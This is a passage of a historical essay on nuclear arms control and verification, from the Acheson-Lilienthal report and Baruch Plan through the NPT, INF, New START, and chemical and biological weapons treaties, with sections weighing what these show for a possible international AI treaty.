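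## From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1945 to today

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No other state had such a weapon, but many of the scientists who worked on it warned that the monopoly would not last. In November President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada announced that they would seek international control of atomic energy, and in December Joseph Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. Unlike the League of Nations, which had asked its members to reduce weapons that most of them had, the new commission had to deal with a weapon that one member had and another was secretly trying to build.

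### Why the first planners distrusted inspection

Five consultants to the US State Department wrote the first detailed plan in about seven weeks. They were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb; David Lilienthal, who ran a government electricity corporation; and three company executives. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), was published in March 1946. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that oversaw their work. The consultants concluded unanimously that the obvious idea, a ban on atomic weapons checked by inspectors, offered no prospect of security.

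Their main reason was that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb require largely the same mines, plants and skills. A state could build most of a bomb programme legally, and the others would have only its word that it would stop there. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards, and a single uranium-enrichment plant of one common type might need 300 of them. They could not recognise a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, so they would have to know as much as the people they were inspecting. But few able scientists would want to spend their careers auditing others. Barnard and colleagues also expected people, Americans as much as anyone, to resent foreigners who questioned them and saw their trade secrets. Even an honest state would worry about a neighbour's growing atomic industry, which would give it a reason to start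 secret work of its own.

The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from states. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material, and do its own research, including on explosives. Governments and companies could still run power stations and use radioactive materials in medicine, under licence. Inspection would be much easier because no state could lawfully enrich uranium, so an inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not have to prove what it was for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if a government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

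The scheme depended on two technical beliefs. One was that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which the consultants considered scarce enough to control. The other was that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in a form of the same element that made it unusable in bombs and was hard to remove. Within two weeks of publication, doubts about denaturing led the government to convene a group of bomb scientists to review it, according to a press notice, the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The doubters were right. The consultants had admitted that new discoveries might move the line between safe and dangerous work, but the line they drew was already wrong because, without denaturing, ordinary reactor fuel was less safe to leave with states than they had hoped.

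### Who would be exposed first

The consultants said much less about how to move from an American monopoly to international ownership. In their closing section, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they insisted only that the authority begin with raw materials. They left the order of the other steps to diplomats because they thought it might determine whether states accepted the plan, but not whether the plan worked. They also reassured American readers that bomb-making plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, leaving the country well placed if the plan collapsed partway. Acheson's committee added that the United States would decide for itself when to stop making bombs.

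Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the UN commission. In June 1946 Baruch proposed a version with several changes. Private companies would keep mining and refining. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no state could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it. The control system would start with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union, and the United States would give up its bombs last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about later technologies such as AI, suggests that Baruch wanted to limit the risk to the United States if the Soviets cheated. He also did not want to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's plan.

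Baruch and the Soviet delegates argued at length about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. The League's experience supports him. Britain and France did not cut off Italy's oil in 1935, even though no veto prevented them from doing so.

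Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within days with a plan that reversed the Baruch Plan's order by putting disarmament before oversight. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council, where the permanent members would keep their veto, would then exchange information and oversee compliance. Each state would punish violations under its own laws.

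Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, foreign surveyors would have learned where Soviet uranium was while American factories went on making bombs. If the United States had then abandoned the plan, the Soviet Union would have lost some of the secrecy that protected its programme from attack. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress. Baruch was asking them to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had shown that inspection worked. The Soviet army would still have been in central Europe, and Soviet scientists could have continued working on a bomb in secret.

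A compromise in small, matched steps was hard to arrange because the two sides had different things to give up. The United States could rebuild its bombs if it kept its plants and trained staff, but the Soviet Union could not make its mines and laboratories secret again after revealing them. American officials also disagreed among themselves about the sequence. In November 1945 the science administrator Vannevar Bush proposed strict stages, beginning with the exchange of basic science and ending with the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. State Department officials loosened the sequence a month later. Secretary of State James Byrnes then left key passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, and had to add them after Truman objected.

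In December 1946 the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet abstention was in effect a veto, because the plan was pointless without the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

The negotiation stalled over the order of steps, but a better order might not have saved it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had also lost hope and, like the Soviets, was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Oppenheimer called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory).

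### Secrecy, cynics and scientists

Zaidi and Dafoe ask whether people in power would put aside narrow interests and cooperate when faced with a technology that threatens civilisation. They focus on 1943 to 1951 and rely mostly on historians' work, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*. Their account mainly covers American decisions because much less has been published about Soviet ones. Because this is a single case, they draw their lessons more from how people behaved along the way than from the outcome.

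Surprisingly, a proposal to hand the world's uranium to an international body became the basis of official American policy within months. People had just lived through a catastrophic war and expected the next one to destroy whole cities. Governments were already setting up new international institutions, and the scientists who supported international control were national heroes.

Much of this support was shallow. Some officials backed international control because it was popular, or because they expected the Soviets to refuse and take the blame. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy out of Congress's hands. Baruch and his advisers were content with no deal, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe still think such supporters may be essential, since they hold powerful posts and can make a radical plan official. But they drop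 it as soon as circumstances change. Officials close to retirement may be better allies. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest appeal for cooperation with Moscow just before he left office.

Secrecy made American judgement worse. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and the chemist James Conant had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up in as little as four, but secrecy rules kept them and other doubters from challenging Groves effectively. The military also hid the size of the American arsenal from its own planners. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. If Truman had known how few bombs he had and how soon Stalin would have some, he might have valued the monopoly less. Secrecy also made the public easier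 to frighten. After news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, support for sharing control fell sharply.

Public opinion was mixed, so politicians on both sides could claim that the public agreed with them. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought that other countries would soon have it. A month later 67 percent wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 percent favoured control through the Security Council.

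The scientists were indispensable but often outmanoeuvred. The other consultants knew little about atomic energy until Oppenheimer taught them, and many scientists predicted the Soviet bomb far more accurately than Groves did. The scientists had no plan for the spy scandal or for Baruch's appointment, however. They also spent much of 1946 fighting to keep the American atomic programme under civilian control, which left them less time for the international plan. Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to learn politics and find allies early, and suggest that shaping the debate may be worth more than a little extra research.

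Better politics would probably not have been enough. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if history had been very different, for instance if the two countries had been equally strong or the Soviet Union had accepted a junior place in the world. They also report that several American generals, and by some accounts the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured attacking or threatening the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. But the American public was tired of war, and the air force had too few bombs and did not know where the Soviet plants were.

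Zaidi and Dafoe share many of the critics' doubts about comparing AI with nuclear weapons, including the doubt about private companies. They add that many more people understand AI than understood atomic technology in the 1940s, and that AI's dangers are harder to picture. They also thought a few differences make AI easier to govern, since today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than Truman and Stalin did. They made that judgement before the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and it looks less secure now.

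### The smaller bargain

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan called Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The IAEA began work in 1957 to promote that technology and check that recipients kept their promise. States kept control of the dangerous plants, and the agency inspected some of them. The agency did not own the world's uranium, which by then had proved too plentiful for anyone to control.

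This was close to the arrangement the consultants of 1946 had called hopeless, and some of their fears came true. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the inspectors until its defeat in 1991. But most states with nuclear industries never tried to build a bomb. The consultants had assumed that rivalry would push any capable state to build one, and they underestimated how many governments could be persuaded that they were safer without the bomb.

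The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in July 1968 and in force since 1970, turned that persuasion into a general bargain. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other members promise not to acquire it and must accept IAEA safeguards, which use accounting and inspections to check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use.

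In return, the treaty recognises the right of all members to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those that can to share the technology. In Article VI, every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline. The members without nuclear weapons had some leverage at first, because the treaty was due to expire after 25 years unless members extended it, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

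West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would expose their industrial secrets while American and British competitors escaped inspection. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA as well. India objected on principle to dividing states into those allowed nuclear weapons and those forbidden them, and it never joined. For many other states that gave up the bomb, the treaty's largest benefit was that they could expect their neighbours to give it up too and could use the inspections to check whether they had.

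### Guarantees, refusals and one departure

States with powerful enemies also needed protection. The United States had promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which made it easier for countries that could have built bombs to agree not to. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. South Korea had started a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, and the United States stopped it by threatening to weaken the alliance. Some countries without such a promise also decided against the bomb, including neutral Sweden, which had spent years on research.

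States outside the alliances were promised much less. In June 1968 the Security Council welcomed a promise by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to seek help for any non-nuclear member of the treaty attacked with nuclear weapons, but each of the three could veto that help. The promise was not worth much to India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962 and had seen China test a bomb in 1964. Ukraine's experience has made such promises look weaker still. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

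Pakistan would not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without India, and neither has joined. Israel, widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, has also stayed out. South Sudan is the only other UN member that never joined.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985 but did not allow full inspections until 1992, when the IAEA found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The agency asked to see two suspicious sites. In March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice expired. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching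 uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993.

The Security Council took no action against North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and North Korea has tested five more since. China did not want to bring down a neighbouring government, and an attack would have endangered Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Inspectors had raised the alarm more than a decade before the test, so the failure was one of enforcement. The treaty's notice period for withdrawal was supposed to give other states time to act, but they could not agree on what to do.

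### Nine nuclear-armed states

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that between 15 and 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026, nine states have them.

| State | First test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia (as Soviet Union) | 1949 | nuclear-weapon state |
| Britain | 1952 | nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
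| China | 1964 | nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| India | 1974 | never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | never joined |

South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the NPT with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This is plausible but hard to prove. Kennedy was warning of what could happen, and many of the countries that stopped short had little desire for a bomb or had an ally that opposed it. The treaty made their restraint visible and gave suppliers a reason to refuse sales, which probably helped undecided countries hold back. It did not stop the four states in the table that most wanted the bomb after 1967 or had just acquired it.

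The five nuclear-weapon states have kept their side of the bargain less well. The United States and Russia have far fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War, but all five states still have arsenals, and China's is growing. The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. Russia, China and Iran blocked a fallback agreement on review procedures, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

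Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, which disagreed about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final text also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, according to a summary in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty's obligations remain in force despite the conference's failure, and the UN still counts 191 members, including North Korea. But Iran's case has damaged both halves of the bargain. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, then bombed facilities that were under inspection. Other governments could conclude that cheating is dangerous, or that a state without the bomb cannot rely on the treaty to protect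 it.

### Would states accept two classes for AI?

A similar treaty for AI would let the states that already train frontier models continue, while the others gave up such training in return for access to the models and a promise of future restraint. States would be harder to persuade to join than they were with the NPT. Japan and West Germany agreed not to build nuclear weapons and still became richer than most states that had them, because a country can run reactors, factories and research laboratories without nuclear weapons. With AI, the permitted civilian use is itself a source of power. A model that speeds up a country's medical research could also improve its weapons and cyberattacks, and a state that could not build its own models would fall behind even in the civilian work the treaty allowed.

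Access to someone else's model would only partly make up for this. A reactor keeps running for a while after a quarrel with its supplier, but a company that hosts a model on its own computers can cut off a foreign customer the same day. An American promise to defend Japan eased the fear that might have led Japan to build a bomb, but no military guarantee would ease a country's fear of depending on the guarantor for a large part of its economy. Because Article VI set no deadline for disarmament, the excluded states would also ask for a promise of restraint with dates in it. If negotiators separated the two groups by a cutoff date, as the NPT does, every government or company close to the frontier would have a reason to qualify before it.

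Many states might still sign, since they could not afford to train a frontier model anyway and would gain access or some say over safety. By Downs and colleagues' test, such a treaty would be shallow, because most members would be giving up something they were not going to do. It would also not limit the most dangerous competition, because the United States and China would both be among the states allowed to train frontier models. The NPT similarly left the American and Soviet arsenals to separate negotiations.

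The alternative is a limit that applies equally to everyone, which brings back the problem of 1946. Either the leader would have to slow down before it could be sure its rival was complying, or the rival would have to open its data centres before the leader had slowed down. The two sides are at least closer now, since Finke estimates that the best American and Chinese models are only months apart, whereas the United States had a monopoly on the bomb when Baruch was negotiating. Rough equality is one of the conditions under which Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal might have been possible. A pause in training is also easier to reverse than the destruction of a bomb, so each side could take smaller risks at a time. Existing models are harder to limit because their owners can copy them, and an inspector who watched a government delete one copy could not know whether it had kept another.

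## How arms control learned to check compliance, 1963 to 2026

After the American and Soviet governments failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, they spent four decades looking for smaller agreements that each side could check. At first they limited only what they could observe from outside the other's territory. Foreign inspectors first took up posts at a missile factory in 1988.

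### Limits that nobody had to visit

Talks on ending nuclear tests began in 1958. Other countries could detect a test in the air, under water or in space, because fallout, sound or radiation travelled far beyond the tester's borders. A small underground explosion was harder to identify, because it could look like an earthquake on the seismometers of the time. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, and by early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and suspected that the visitors would be spies. In August the two governments and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground, a ban they could check without visits.

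The 1963 treaty reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race, because both sides moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before. Meanwhile, seismologists became much better at telling explosions from earthquakes. A 1996 treaty would ban every test, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the network of 300 sensor stations that already monitors for violations. The stations detected all six of North Korea's tests. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

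Satellites made it possible to check a missile freeze without inspectors. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and asked for inspectors to check it, which the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a similar freeze without inspectors. Each side monitored the other with its own national technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide its missiles from it. Because satellites could count silos and submarines but could not see inside a missile, the agreement limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their totals rose steeply through the 1970s.

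Political scientists disagree about what had changed since 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits better satellites. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) put more weight on changes in the rockets. In 1962 American intelligence found that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so even a clear photograph could not show what a rocket was for. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites.

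Both changes happened in the same years, so it is hard to tell from the record which mattered more. If the satellites did, better instruments may make possible a limit that is impossible today. If the rockets mattered more, negotiators have to wait until the forbidden thing looks different from the permitted one, or write the difference into the treaty. Negotiators tried the latter in SALT II (1979), which required bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles to look different from those that did not.

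### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites could not do the same for the intermediate-range missiles both sides aimed at targets in and around Europe. They were smaller than the long-range missiles and travelled on trucks, often at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then worked out what Soviet inspectors would see on return visits, including stealth technology and radar, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either.

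The second round succeeded because the negotiators asked for less. According to Coe and Vaynman, from 1986 the Americans looked for the least access that would still make cheating risky. They settled on intrusive inspection, with permanent access to one production plant on each side. A sensor at the gate would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made in the same buildings. Everybody understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and they were willing to embarrass them.

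The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Utah, and American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. The treaty allowed inspections for thirteen years, until 2001, and from then on each side relied on its own intelligence.

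American intelligence later concluded that Russia had been testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, since about 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, sanctioned two Russian companies in 2017 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied that the missile flew far enough to break the limit, and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania violated the treaty.

A paper from the American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act seriously on them, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The six years between the first tests and the public accusation fit that argument. But American officials also had to protect their sources and persuade their allies, and even after doing both they had no good response. Leaving the treaty allowed Russia to deploy openly the missile it had been accused of hiding.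 It also allowed the United States to build such missiles, which some officials wanted anyway because the treaty had never bound China.

### The end of New START

The two governments built on the INF inspections to verify limits on their long-range missiles, which mattered most to them. START I, signed in 1991, combined satellites, data exchanges, short-notice visits and monitors stationed permanently at some factories. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, and the owner covered the warheads so that inspectors could see only how many there were.

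Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts what followed. In January 2023 the US State Department formally reported that Russia was in breach. In February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would respect the numerical limits, but each was less able to verify that the other was doing so. They had already abandoned the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes.

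New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but received no answer. Washington did not want to limit itself while China was building up. Accounts differ on whether the two sides reached any informal understanding. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), published two days after the expiry, mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the two countries have no treaties limiting their arsenals, no informal understandings and no negotiations, for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents remain in force.

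On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not mention cuts. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* explains that China, with more than 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 each, to reduce first. Russia also wants British and French weapons to count. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. By 1985 their governments had already spent years bargaining over a particular class of missile, whereas the three governments of 2026 have not agreed on whose weapons to discuss.

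### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Through the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, measured the declared fuel and found it all there. In nearby buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium by an electromagnetic method. The Americans had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and later described it publicly.

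The inspectors had done what their rules required. In the early 1970s, states with large nuclear industries had insisted that routine inspections be limited to agreed points in declared plants. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed grounds for suspicion and had little information of its own. Iraq's secret programme came to light only after the country's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying the enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

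The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can add to its existing safeguards. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site, and can take swabs that reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it remains voluntary. Iran applied it without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021.

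Baker finds no known major failure of detection under this stronger system, whereas its predecessor repeatedly missed undeclared plants. Even under the older rules, other states discovered each secret programme, or its government gave it up, before it produced a weapon. This record includes only the violations that somebody eventually found. Outsiders also deserve much of the credit. Inspectors depend on intelligence agencies for tips about where to look, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

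### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspectors. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, and did not think the ban needed much checking. A member that suspected another of breaking the ban could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

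The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it behind an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The United States raised the matter within a year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no treaty body had the power to inspect the site. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

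From 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant laboratories, receive visits and accept investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of their own defensive research without catching a determined cheat. They had reason to doubt that visits would catch cheats, since a laboratory can make a vaccine and a weapon with much of the same equipment and can destroy a culture quickly. But the rejection left the convention with voluntary reports, which had not revealed the Soviet programme.

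The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the verification system that the biological treaty lacks. Members declare their weapons and the factories that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them routinely. Chemical companies helped write the rules and obtained the right to cover up sensitive equipment during a visit. Any member can also demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. A government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would be embarrassed, and the other side might demand one in return.

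In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. With that, all of the more than 72,000 tonnes that eight states had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention had been destroyed under inspection. This cost tens of billions of dollars, so the treaty required more than promises. Compliance was easier because most of these states' armies no longer considered chemical weapons very useful.

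Syria's government thought chemical weapons were useful. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states removed and destroyed, but the declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 its air force used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase that month. A joint UN and OPCW investigation named the Syrian government as responsible, and Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal. The United States, Britain and France struck three more sites in 2018 after a chlorine attack. OPCW members took away Syria's vote in 2021. Inspectors began to get the cooperation they had asked for only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

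### Catching a breach and acting on it

In several of these cases, the parties had enough evidence of a breach but could not agree on a response, or had no useful response available. Yet people debating verification often assume that a proven breach will have consequences.

| Breach | How it came to light | What other states did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, from the 1970s | the 1979 leak, then defectors | accused Moscow, with no power to inspect | detection, then response |
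| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 | defeat in war, then inspections | removed or destroyed the equipment | detection |
| Syria's chemical attacks after 2013 | victims, then OPCW and UN investigators | limited air strikes, loss of voting rights | response |
| Russia's INF missile | American intelligence | sanctions, then American withdrawal | response |
| Russia's refusal of New START inspections | Russia announced it | suspended Russian inspectors' access in turn | response |

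Inspectors caught North Korea's false account of its plutonium in 1992, so the failure there was in the response. Detection has clearly improved since 1991, at least for nuclear weapons, but responses have not improved comparably. Governments can be persuaded by one shocking failure to give inspectors new powers, but their response to a violation depends each time on what the offender can do to the states that would punish it. Iraq could do little in 1991 because it had lost a war and had no protector, while Russia has thousands of warheads and a Security Council veto.

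### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman think a state may reject an arms agreement even if it means to comply, because inspections would reveal more than its compliance. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns where the doors, guards and radars are, and the inspecting state could use this in an attack. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Governments usually explain the lack of an agreement by the fear that the other side would cheat, but Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that meant to comply could ease that fear by allowing inspections.

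In their model, state B could secretly arm and state A could respond with its own arming or with war. They could instead agree that B will not arm and that A will reward it for holding back. B keeps the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is B's expected gain from one attempt to cheat. The attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G more to B than being caught and punished, and δ discounts this gain because it arrives a period later. The left side is B's expected loss from the attempt. S is the saving from avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the largest reward A can offer. B loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes visible, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, which happens with probability τ.

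A forbidden capability that a state can acquire quickly needs much closer watching. With invented values of δ = 0.95, S = 3, G = 12 and k = 0.1, if an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, A must detect a failed attempt about 29 percent of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the required rate of detection rises to about 71 percent. When satellites or spies detect enough, the parties can do without inspectors, as they did under the Washington Naval Treaty and SALT I.

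When satellites and spies are not enough, B has to open its territory to inspection, and openness (τ) then has an upper limit as well. Beyond that limit, A learns so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm B than to keep the agreement. If the least openness that reassures A is greater than the most that is safe for B, no agreement is possible, even if B has no wish to cheat. In the model without this trade-off, some level of inspection would support an agreement however strong the temptation to cheat.

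Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, intending to resume them after sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. It mainly obstructed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the programmes, which also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq no longer had the weapons. Other scholars reply that no inspection could have proved the weapons were gone. Coe and Vaynman point out that American investigators established this after the invasion at modest cost, but they did so in an occupied country, on terms that no government in power would accept.

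In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspection of armies and air forces, partly because inspectors would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing in Britain's promise to help it against Germany.

The arms races in the paper's three settings account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, but the trade-off arose only sometimes in those settings, and other obstacles were also present. The model also assumes that A withdraws B's reward once it catches B cheating. In the Russian and Syrian cases, the other parties had little to withdraw. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds domestic politics to the explanation, arguing that a change of leadership or social unrest can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement. Gorbachev came to power two years before the INF Treaty, which seems to fit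 this argument.

The tension eases if both sides trust a neutral inspector to report only whether a state is complying, if remote sensors improve, or if the inspected society is already so open that visits reveal little more. Negotiators can also choose which sites inspectors may visit. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, inspectors had wide access to reactors and enrichment plants but no easy access to military bases, where inspections could have revealed targets for bombing.

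### Technologies with civilian twins

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have limited many weapons. Vaynman and Volpe ask which kinds of dual-use technology are hard to control. Their first variable is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use by physical appearance, production, deployment and the speed of conversion. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, the parties need closer inspection. The second variable is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspection is more dangerous because inspectors see much besides what they came to check.

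They scored 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Some changed character over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
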